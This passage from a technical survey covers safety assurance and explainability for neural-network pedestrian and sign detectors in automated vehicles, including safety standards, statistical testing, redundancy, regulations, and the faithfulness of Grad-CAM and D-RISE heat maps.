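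The requirement to detect people whose legs are hidden does not correspond to any particular weight in a network, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors on the examples. Some researchers try to restore part of this link by tracing requirements to prototypes. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish two obstacles to checking a network against its requirements. People cannot interpret the implementation, and there may be no complete specification to check it against. A training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the examples someone collected rather than every possible input.

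To measure the effect, they went through the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 and judged which verification and testing methods would still work under each obstacle. They gave a method a weight $R$ of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, and set $C$ to 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted share that survives, averaged over the four integrity levels:

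$$S = \frac{\sum C \times R}{\sum R}$$

| Situation | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A traffic-sign classifier is close to the lower row, since the law specifies what signs look like. A pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can remain. The scores count methods and do not measure how much safety each one provides, but they show that unreadable weights rule out most of the ways to inspect a network and hardly affect the ways to test it.

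Salay and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2017 for the 34 techniques that apply to individual software components. About 40% did not apply to machine learning. One is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which makes programs easier to read but is irrelevant to a trained network because it has no variable names. Other techniques apply without changes. For example, engineers can test how faults affect a network by breaking some of its connections or changing weights at random. A walk-through, in which people go through the implementation step by step, would need to be adapted because people cannot follow the weights.

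An explanation would help a reviewer check a network's logic. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. If a readable explanation showed that a network finds legs by looking for an upper body, as the network in the cardboard-box experiment apparently did, a reviewer would see the problem at once. The explanation would have to be faithful, though, or the reviewer would be checking logic that the network does not use.

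Retraining makes such a review harder to reuse. Salay and colleagues note that retraining the same kind of network, even on the same data, can produce one that behaves similarly but has a very different internal structure. Unedited code, by contrast, stays the same between releases. An explanation of one trained network may not hold for its successor, so engineers would have to produce and check a new one. Partly for this reason, Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end networks, where even the division into components can change with each training run.

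### Failures without a fault

A detector can miss a person even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Abrecht and colleagues extend its cause-and-effect model to neural networks by adding a *safety concern*, their term for the source of a weakness. The table applies the extended model to their example of an unfamiliar stop sign and to a hypothetical detector that has never learned to recognise people wearing reflective strips.

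| Step in the chain | Stop sign | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | No similar signs in the training data | No reflective strips in the training data |
| Functional insufficiency | The network cannot generalise to such signs | The network cannot generalise to such clothing |
| Triggering condition | A sign of this design appears | A road worker crosses at night |
| Output insufficiency | The network does not recognise the sign | The network reports no person |
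| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle drives through the junction | The vehicle does not brake |

The chain can end before any harm occurs. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another that also requires stopping, the vehicle still stops. In the pedestrian example, a radar might detect the worker the camera network missed.

Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers can test and fix known hazardous scenarios. For unknown ones, the standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in use for new risks. Much of the work is therefore finding unknown triggering conditions, and an explanation of the network's behaviour can suggest which conditions to test. If it indicates that a detector relies on the contrast between a person's legs and the road,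 an engineer can test the detector on people in long coats before a vehicle encounters them in traffic. Because the test checks whether the suspicion was right, even an imperfect explanation could be useful.

Abrecht and colleagues list "incomprehensibility" among fourteen safety concerns. They trace it to the network's learned features, which often make little sense to people, and to the many neurons and non-linear steps between those features and the output. A safety argument should identify the sources of errors and show that engineers have dealt with them. If nobody can understand the network, that argument has to rely mostly on statistical tests of a black box. Such tests can also hide differences between networks, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks with the same performance may have completely different weaknesses.

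### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document it can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, specify and check its datasets, test the trained model and monitor it in use. For the pedestrian detector, a safety requirement could therefore specify how many small images of children at night the test set must contain. Such a requirement would have exposed the weakness of a test set with only 68 children in its night images.

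*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares nine standards and regulations and finds that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. The paper reports that this standard directly addresses the lack of explainability, as well as weak generalisation and robustness. The countermeasures it cites from the standard are redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). None of these tells an engineer why a network produced an output, and the paper's account of the standard mentions no level of explainability that a network must reach. A manufacturer can therefore use explanations in its safety argument, but has to justify what they contribute. Researchers have begun to help by scoring explanation methods against individual clauses of the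 standards.

### Can testing and redundancy replace explanations?

The scores from Salay and Czarnecki also suggest a simpler approach. If testing works almost as well on a network that engineers can't interpret, they could ignore its weights, test-drive the car until they have shown that the failure rate is low, and add a second sensor to cover the remaining failures.

The first part of this plan requires a lot of driving. Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some target, the engineers must drive so far that a system failing at the target rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

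$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a test fleet must drive about 300 million km without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one per 100 million km. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need almost seven years. One failure would raise the required distance to 474 million km, and two would raise it to 630 million km.

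Robotaxi fleets now drive such distances. Waymo's has driven more than 200 million miles (over 320 million km), slightly more than the rule requires. Such a record is valuable because it shows what happened on the road, whatever the cause, and engineers can use it without a theory of how the network works. It would meet the target in the example only if it contained no failure of the relevant kind. Engineers can also count milder events, such as late braking, which are frequent enough to measure over much shorter distances, but they then have to argue that fewer of these events also mean fewer collisions.

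However, a fleet's record applies only to the software that produced it, and Waymo's total covers several generations of networks. On a strict reading, every new network starts with no record. Engineers can run a new network on recordings of old drives, but they must argue that those recordings contain the situations in which it fails. A company launching its first vehicle has no fleet record.

The record also applies only to the streets and people the fleet has encountered. Suppose that a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 10,000 km, and that its detector always misses people wearing reflective strips but never misses anyone else. If one pedestrian in 100,000 wears such strips, the car fails once every billion kilometres. It meets the target easily, and has a 74% chance of completing 300 million km without a failure. If the company then sends the same car to a district full of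 roadworks, where one pedestrian in 100 wears strips, it fails once every million kilometres, a hundred times more often than the target allows. An engineer who knew that the strips caused the misses could have predicted this increase, but the original statistics, though correct, did not reveal it.

Redundant sensors could reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. By the rule of three, engineers could check each system with about 3,000 pedestrians, whereas testing the pair directly would take about three million.

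This reduction in testing depends on the two sensors' misses being independent. If 1% of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also blind the lidar, such as thick fog, and the rest are independent, both sensors will miss about 11 pedestrians in a million instead of one. To rule this out by testing alone, engineers would have to collect about 3,000 camera misses and find that the lidar detected the person every time. At one camera miss per 1,000 pedestrians, that would take three million pedestrians, so the reduction in testing would be lost.

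Showing independence therefore requires, at least in part, an argument about the causes of failure. Physics can provide some of that argument. For example, lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should not affect it as it does a camera. The argument is weaker for two camera networks trained on the same images. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them can reveal a possible error. They also suggest simple partial specifications, such as a rule that rejects any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. This rule removes some false alarms but cannot recover a person whom every recogniser missed.

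Testing and redundancy can provide most of the numbers in a safety case without any explanation of the network. They work only if future conditions resemble the tested ones and the sensors fail for different reasons. An explanation could support or undermine both assumptions. If engineers learned that two networks both depend on visible legs to detect a pedestrian, they would expect both to fail when a parked car hides the legs. Targeted tests could reveal the same weakness, but only if someone thought to include parked cars.

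### A missing explanation as an indirect hazard

In their April 2026 risk assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues examined five limitations of neural networks in camera-based perception. They combined the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. The threat analysis rates an attack's impact and feasibility. The table summarises the hazards they derived and their ratings of the risk from attackers.

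| Limitation | Hazard | Risk from attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | High |
| Efficiency | The network responds too late for the vehicle to brake or steer | Medium to low |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot validate or debug the network, so its failure modes stay hidden | Medium |
| Plausibility | The network reports false obstacles and the vehicle makes a wrong manoeuvre | Medium |
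| Robustness | Manipulated inputs make the network misclassify objects | High |

Pavlitska and colleagues describe the lack of explainability as "not directly hazardous"; a network that nobody understands does no harm as long as its outputs are right. The danger is that another weakness, such as poor generalisation, goes unnoticed because engineers cannot trace errors to their causes. Pavlitska and colleagues still give this hazard the worst controllability rating, C3, because a driver would not know that anything was wrong. Their safety goal is that engineers can monitor perception failures and trace them. For security, they recommend explanation methods and logging, because an attacker could cause misclassifications that nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

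They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, made without accident data or a wider panel of experts. The distinction between direct and indirect hazards is more useful than the individual ratings. It implies that an explanation improves safety only if someone uses it to find and fix a weakness in the network, so a manufacturer does not reduce the risk just by adding explanations to its reports.

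### The law in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions described in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to make it national law. Both cover systems that do all of the driving within stated conditions, even if a person must sometimes take over. Neither covers driver assistance, so they would not apply to the emergency braking that IIHS tested.

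Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. This is consistent with the January start given in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had projected that the regulation would take effect in about a month.

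The UN rules contain few fixed tests. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. A manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The safety case must consist of claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

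The US road-safety regulator NHTSA's notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the topics that the draft global regulation covers: driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring after release. None of the listed items requires a manufacturer to explain why a network produced a particular output. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech.

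The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. Its recitals call for a safety management system, reports on vehicles in use, and criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. They also call for criteria to assess validation results, especially those from simulation. The recitals therefore ask for the vehicle's safety to be justified, but they do not require explanations of individual network outputs.

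The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, affects vehicles mostly indirectly. As adopted in 2024, it lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2(2) only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by that section. The articles on transparency and human oversight are not among them, although Pavlitska and colleagues count automated driving among the high-risk applications for which the Act mandates transparency, robustness and human oversight. Articles 107 and 109 amend the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components. One of those requirements, in Article 13, is that a system must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. A future vehicle rule could turn this into a requirement for explanations.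 The Act's individual right to an explanation, in Article 86, does not cover a car's perception network, because it applies to a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Safety-case reviews could also create a need for explanations, since an assessor can reject an argument that does not show why a known type of miss will not recur. Assessors have little guidance on what to accept. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a proposal for a UN working group on AI in vehicles, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop such systems. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the group drafting the automated-driving rules has asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments.

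## What does a heat map show, and can it be relied on?

A manufacturer that wants to show an assessor why its detector reported a pedestrian will probably start with a heat map, the most common kind of explanation for image networks. A heat map shows how much each region of the image mattered to an output, and methods differ in how they calculate this. Grad-CAM uses numbers inside the network, while D-RISE hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes.

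### Grad-CAM

The later layers of an image network produce a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where the network has found one particular pattern. Grad-CAM merges these maps into a single picture for a chosen class, such as "stop". Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the class score for every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
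2. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and set negative values to zero.

If $y$ is the class score, $A^k$ is feature map number $k$ and $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Suppose a sign classifier has only two feature maps, each with two by two cells. The first responds to red surfaces and the second to leaves:

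$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients of the "stop" score are 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 for the red map, which average 0.5. For the leaf map they are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average −0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.6 \\ 0 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

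Only the upper left cell lights up. In the lower left, the red surface adds 1 and the leaves subtract 1, so the map shows nothing there, although removing the leaves would raise the score. On the right, the leaves lower the "stop" score, but the last step replaces negative values with zero. A dark area in a Grad-CAM picture therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored that part of the image.

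Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers and does not transfer easily to detectors. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied it to YOLOv3, a widely used detector, and got maps that highlighted all objects of a similar category instead of the one being explained. In a crowd, such a map would not show why the detector found one particular person.

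### D-RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed D-RISE as an alternative. It extends RISE, a method for classifiers, and needs only a detector's inputs and outputs. To explain one detected pedestrian, D-RISE makes thousands of copies of the image, hides random parts of each, and runs the detector on all of them. If the detector usually finds the pedestrian when the head is visible and usually misses them when it is covered, the head must have mattered to the detection.

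The software measures survival by comparing the original detection $t$ with every box $j$ that the detector proposes for a masked copy. It multiplies three numbers: the overlap of the two boxes (IoU), the similarity of their class probabilities, and the detector's score $O_j$ for whether the new box contains any object at all. The best match gives the weight of mask $i$:

$$w_i = \max_j \ \mathrm{IoU}(t,j)\cdot\cos(P_t,P_j)\cdot O_j$$

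The heat map is the weighted sum of the masks, where a mask $M_i$ is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

If the best box in one masked copy has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object score of 0.9, the mask's weight is their product, about 0.65. If another mask covers the head and shoulders and the three numbers drop to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is 0.06. Pixels that were visible mostly in the high-weight copies appear bright.

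With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics processor. Engineers can therefore use it for offline analysis, but it is too slow to run in a moving car.

### What engineers use heat maps for

In safety work, engineers mainly use heat maps to find shortcuts. A test score cannot reveal a shortcut that is also present in the test images, but a heat map might highlight a hedge next to a correctly labelled stop sign. Because each map covers only one image, engineers also combine many of them.

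Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the heat maps of all detections in each category of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The average map for sinks was bright above the sink because the detector had learned to use the tap, even though the annotators had left it outside the bounding box. For people, the upper body mattered most on average.

This last result seems to conflict with the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, in which hidden legs raised the miss rate more than a hidden head or arm did. Both can be true, because the detectors and images were different and the average map covers only people whom the detector found. The map shows what supported the successful detections, which may not be what was missing when the detector failed.

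### Planted shortcuts

For an ordinary network, nobody knows what the correct heat map would look like, so researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the map highlights it.

Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at an upper corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On normal test images, the detector's average precision was 11% lower than before for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs, and barely changed for other objects. When the researchers moved the dot to empty background, YOLOv3 detected a hydrant there, and D-RISE's heat map highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot at the corner, which could have alerted an engineer who knew nothing about the dots. The researchers gave examples but did not report how often the method worked.

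Birchfield, a textbook written largely by an AI model and published with its code, describes an experiment in which a small network learns to tell cats from cars. Every car picture has a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner. The book reports how often the brightest point of the heat map falls inside that square, which covers about 2% of the image. The gradient map in the table comes from a simpler method and shows how strongly each pixel affects the score.

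| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks in the square | Grad-CAM peaks in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Marker on cars | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Marker on cars | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

Both methods find the shortcut when the marker is visible. On clean images, where the corner contains nothing unusual, Grad-CAM still peaks there 92% of the time. That helps an engineer whose test images lack the marker, if they treat a highlighted but empty corner as a warning rather than noise. The test is easy because the marker is conspicuous, always in the same place and on every car.

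Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, tested a shortcut that was rarer and varied in position. They added a watermark to a random corner of some zebra pictures and trained networks to separate zebras from horses. A second program divided each test image into named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and they averaged the heat-map values for each part over all the images. The watermark stood out in these averages once it was on about 15% of the zebra pictures. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, so the shortcut could be detected in the heat maps at a lower share than in the accuracy scores.

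However, the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts. An engineer who doesn't suspect a watermark would not ask the program to look for one. The same applies to any check that starts from a list of things to look for, though an engineer can lengthen the list with little effort.

Of the planted-shortcut tests, the one most relevant to driving gave the least encouraging results. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated images of 82 German sign types by computer, including the 43 in GTSRB. In one version of the dataset, each sign appeared where traffic rules make it likely, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In the other, the backgrounds were random. The researchers trained three kinds of network on both versions and measured how much of each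 heat map fell on the sign.

In 15 of 18 comparisons across networks, camera angles and two heat-map methods, networks trained on matching backgrounds had a smaller share of the heat map on the sign than those trained on random backgrounds, as one would expect if they had learned to use the surroundings. But the effect was small. With Kernel SHAP, which hides patches of the image in many combinations to estimate what each one contributes, the share on the sign was 63.3% for one network trained on matching backgrounds and 65.9% for the same design trained on random ones. With Grad-CAM, the network trained on matching backgrounds had the higher share, at 58.7% compared with 54.7%.

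Other factors changed the maps more than the shortcut did. On the random backgrounds with a frontal camera, Grad-CAM put 55% of the map on the sign for one network design, 82% for a smaller version of it and 92% for an older design. When the researchers trained the first design on triangular signs only, the share of its Kernel SHAP map on the sign rose by 7.4 percentage points. They suggest that a network that must tell triangles from circles needs the edge between sign and background, so some of the "background" in the map is the outline of the sign.

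An engineer therefore can't set a pass mark such as "at least 80% of the heat map must lie on the sign". Whether a network passed would depend mostly on its type and on the heat-map method. Using the background also wasn't clearly a fault in this experiment. Networks trained on matching backgrounds were slightly more accurate on test images with matching backgrounds and usually slightly less accurate on those with random backgrounds, and all accuracies were above 99%. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the vehicle will encounter signs in unusual places.

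### Testing whether a map is faithful

Planted shortcuts test a heat-map method on networks that researchers have deliberately trained to rely on the wrong cues. For the network in the car, engineers need a test that works without knowing which pixels the network relies on, and the most common one is deletion. The software blacks out pixels in order of their heat-map values, highest first, and runs the network again after each step. If the map is faithful, the network's response should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve of response against the share of pixels removed, and lower is better.

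Suppose a detector's response to a pedestrian is 0.8, and software removes pixels from the image, starting with those a heat map ranks as most important. With one heat map, the response falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0 as the software removes 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels. With another, it falls to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The area under the response curve, averaged over that range, is 0.27 for the first map and 0.57 for the second. The first map is more faithful because removing the pixels it ranks highest reduces the response more.

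In the deletion test that Petsiuk and colleagues ran on YOLOv3, where lower scores are better, D-RISE scored 0.044, simple gradients 0.046 and Grad-CAM 0.076. The test gave D-RISE an advantage, because it measured the detector's response with the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to build its maps. D-RISE had a much larger lead on a second measure, with the map's brightest point on the object 85% of the time, against 52% for gradients. This measures plausibility, because it assumes that the detector uses the object. If a detector relied on a blue dot outside the object, a faithful map would fail.

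Deletion can also mislead, because a street scene with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data. The model's response may drop because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence has been removed.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from a more basic requirement, that an explanation of a network should change when the network does. In their first check, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The fully randomised network recognises nothing, so a map that still looks the same cannot explain what the trained network learned. In their second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than guessing on new images.

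Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The maps from both failed methods stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and needs no training.

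This failure is dangerous because the maps look convincing. An edge filter would draw a crisp outline of a pedestrian even if the network's weights were random, but a viewer could take that outline as evidence that the detector recognised a person. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge the maps.

Failing the checks is a reason to reject a method, but passing them doesn't prove that it is reliable. Rejections are also less certain now, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks* found that the outcome depends on the images used.

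*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity check on these pictures.

For detectors, the result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three detectors and scored by eye how much the maps from four methods changed. On their scale, where higher is better, EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two methods and 1 with the other two, Guided Backpropagation and a smoothed version of it. They used only 15 images, but the differences suggest that a manufacturer has to repeat the checks on its own detector. When Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the weights to check D-RISE, its maps became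 unintelligible, as they should.

### An audit on two driving datasets

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) tested whether heat maps for pedestrian detections stay faithful from one set of streets to another. The study ran YOLOv8s, trained on COCO and left unchanged, on images from PIE and JAAD, two datasets recorded from moving vehicles.

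Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 pedestrians from each dataset, all at least 30 pixels tall, and kept those the detector had found with an IoU of at least 0.5. This left 4,386 in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD. The audit used 300 from each dataset, 100 from each third of the detections ranked by confidence.

For each pedestrian, the software cut out a region about three times as wide and tall as the box, and computed a D-RISE map with 2,000 masks. It repeated this with five sets of random masks. The deletion test then blacked out the region in 25 steps, up to a limit that the paper gives as 50% in one place and 30% in another. The detector's response was its confidence multiplied by the overlap with the original box. The response before any deletion, called $f_0$, measures how strong the detection is.

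| Dataset | Confidence | Mean detection strength ($f_0$) | Mean deletion score (lower is more faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.338 | 0.083 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 |
| PIE | High | 0.742 | 0.200 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.229 | 0.039 |
| JAAD | Middle | 0.434 | 0.063 |
| JAAD | High | 0.742 | 0.161 |

In the table, the explanations score best for the detections that the network is least sure of, which are the ones that worry safety engineers most. This is largely an artefact of the scoring. A curve that starts at 0.2 can't enclose an area of more than 0.2 unless the response rises, so even a useless map of such a detection would score better than the good map in the earlier example, which scored 0.27 because its curve started at 0.8.

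The correlation between deletion score and detection strength was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall. With EigenCAM, a faster method that needs only one run of the detector, it was 0.74. A manufacturer that compared raw deletion scores for high-confidence and low-confidence detections would therefore mostly be measuring confidence.

Florez-Zela therefore compared pedestrians from the two datasets only when their detections were about equally strong. For strengths between 0.2 and 0.8, PIE's deletion scores were still higher than JAAD's, by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048 in three successive bands, and all three differences were statistically significant. Within the same band, a randomly chosen pedestrian from PIE would have a less faithful map than one from JAAD about 70% of the time. The differences in the weakest and strongest bands were small and not significant.

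D-RISE was much more faithful than EigenCAM on this test, averaging 0.112 against 0.350, where lower is better. EigenCAM showed no significant difference between the datasets in any band, so only the D-RISE results are evidence of a change from one set of streets to another.

The maps may not have been worse in PIE, because the deletion score also depends on how much of a person the detector needs to see. If pedestrians in PIE were easier to recognise from any one of several body parts, the detector would keep responding for longer as pixels were deleted, even with a perfect map. Deleting pixels in random order would give a baseline for this effect. Florez-Zela names size, occlusion and lighting as possible hidden causes, and the audit covers only one detector. Its practical advice applies either way: engineers should test heat maps separately for each area where the vehicle will drive before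 using them as evidence in a safety case.

### Pedestrians the detector missed

The audit leaves out the pedestrians who matter most, those the detector missed. The detector had no matching box for 1,614 of the 6,000 people sampled from PIE (27%) and 1,253 of the 6,000 from JAAD (21%), even though the software kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001. Many of these people were probably tiny in the resized images, because the detector shrinks each frame to a third of its width, which reduces a person 30 pixels tall to 10. Florez-Zela excluded them because the study's method can only explain detections.

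The audit includes some people whom a car would miss in practice. A third of the detected pedestrians in JAAD had a confidence below 0.164, and a vehicle with a threshold of 0.25 would discard them. But the deletion score is least informative about the map for these weak detections.

Most heat maps for detectors explain only the objects that were detected, although some methods can also explain a missed one. D-RISE compares the detector's proposals with a target box, which a person can draw around a missed object. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that if a map highlights parts of the missed object, the network recognises those parts and the failure probably came later, for example when non-maximum suppression removed the box. If the map highlights nothing, they suggest that the network may never have learned the features it needed.

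*DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, uses a similar idea with gradients. It explains the score of the candidate box closest to the missed object. In one case, the detector missed a motorcycle because it gave it a confidence of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. The map highlighted the motorcycle's tank and throttle. An engineer would treat this miss differently from one where the detector didn't respond at all, because only this one could be fixed by lowering the threshold.

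Even D-RISE heat maps are better at showing what supported a detection than what prevented it. Suppose a detector misses a road worker because of reflective strips. D-RISE would give high weights to the masks that cover the strips, so the strips would appear darker than the rest of the picture. On the usual colour scale, an engineer could easily mistake them for an irrelevant area. A clearer test is to edit only the strips out of the image and see whether the detector then finds the person.

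Engineers can also trace a miss through the detector without drawing a map. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) defines five mechanisms behind misses, each a failure of a particular component. In the two detectors tested, how often each mechanism occurred differed significantly between benchmark images and images from robots. The component responsible for most misses on a benchmark may therefore not be the one responsible for most misses on the road.

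All of these methods need someone to point out the missed object, so they work only on labelled recordings. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes a way to look for misses while the vehicle is driving. When a detector overlooks a traffic sign, some of its internal feature maps usually still have high values at the sign's position. A second network examines places with high values and raises an alarm if it classifies one as a missed sign. This method can't detect a miss if the sign had no effect on the feature maps, and the second network is as hard to interpret as the first.

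Simple counts may be more useful than any heat map for finding out who is at risk. Khoshkdahan and colleagues needed only miss rates for labelled poses to find that detectors do worse on people with their legs together, who are often waiting at a crossing. Feifel and colleagues sort misses by what hid the person, such as another pedestrian or an object. These counts include every labelled pedestrian, detected or not, and engineers can use them to choose which images to examine more closely.

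### Training a network to have better heat maps

If a heat map shows that a network relies on the background, one remedy is explanation-guided training, which can penalise the network whenever its map highlights areas outside the object. This produces better-looking maps, but the network could satisfy the penalty and still rely on the background.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with small pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the decisive test, the shortcut agreed with the label only by chance, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

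Two of their methods acted on the heat map: one penalised any part that fell outside the object, and the other rewarded a match with the object's shape. These raised the share of the map on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Another method instead added copies of the images, with only the object visible, to the training data. Accuracy then rose by up to 4.8 points on average, and the network relied more on the object, although its heat maps improved less.

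Heat maps can overstate how much a network has improved. Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their methods to train a network on images with a coloured patch that matched the label 95% of the time. The network became more accurate without the patch and relied on it less. The maps also shifted towards the object, but their faithfulness scores fell. The researchers conclude that training had changed the maps more than it had changed the network. An engineer looking at those maps would underestimate how much the network still used the patch.

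Training on cut-out objects worked best when the shortcut was in a separate part of the image. It helped less against the tint, which also covered the object. By analogy, cutting out traffic signs should help when the shortcut is a hedge in the background, but not when it is on the sign itself. The experiment used small artificial images, so the numbers are unlikely to be the same for pedestrians.

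A manufacturer that trains a network to produce good heat maps can no longer use those maps as an independent check. To find out whether the network still relies on the shortcut, engineers have to test it on images where the shortcut is absent or points to the wrong answer.

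## Can human concepts be read from a network and checked against rules?

A heat map shows which regions of an image mattered, but not which of their properties, such as colour or shape, the network relied on. Concept methods look for such properties inside the network. For example, a pedestrian detector has probably learned something about legs, even though "leg" is not among its outputs. If engineers can find that information, they can compare it with the detector's output, and a leg found where the detector reports no person suggests that it missed a pedestrian.

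### Attaching a probe

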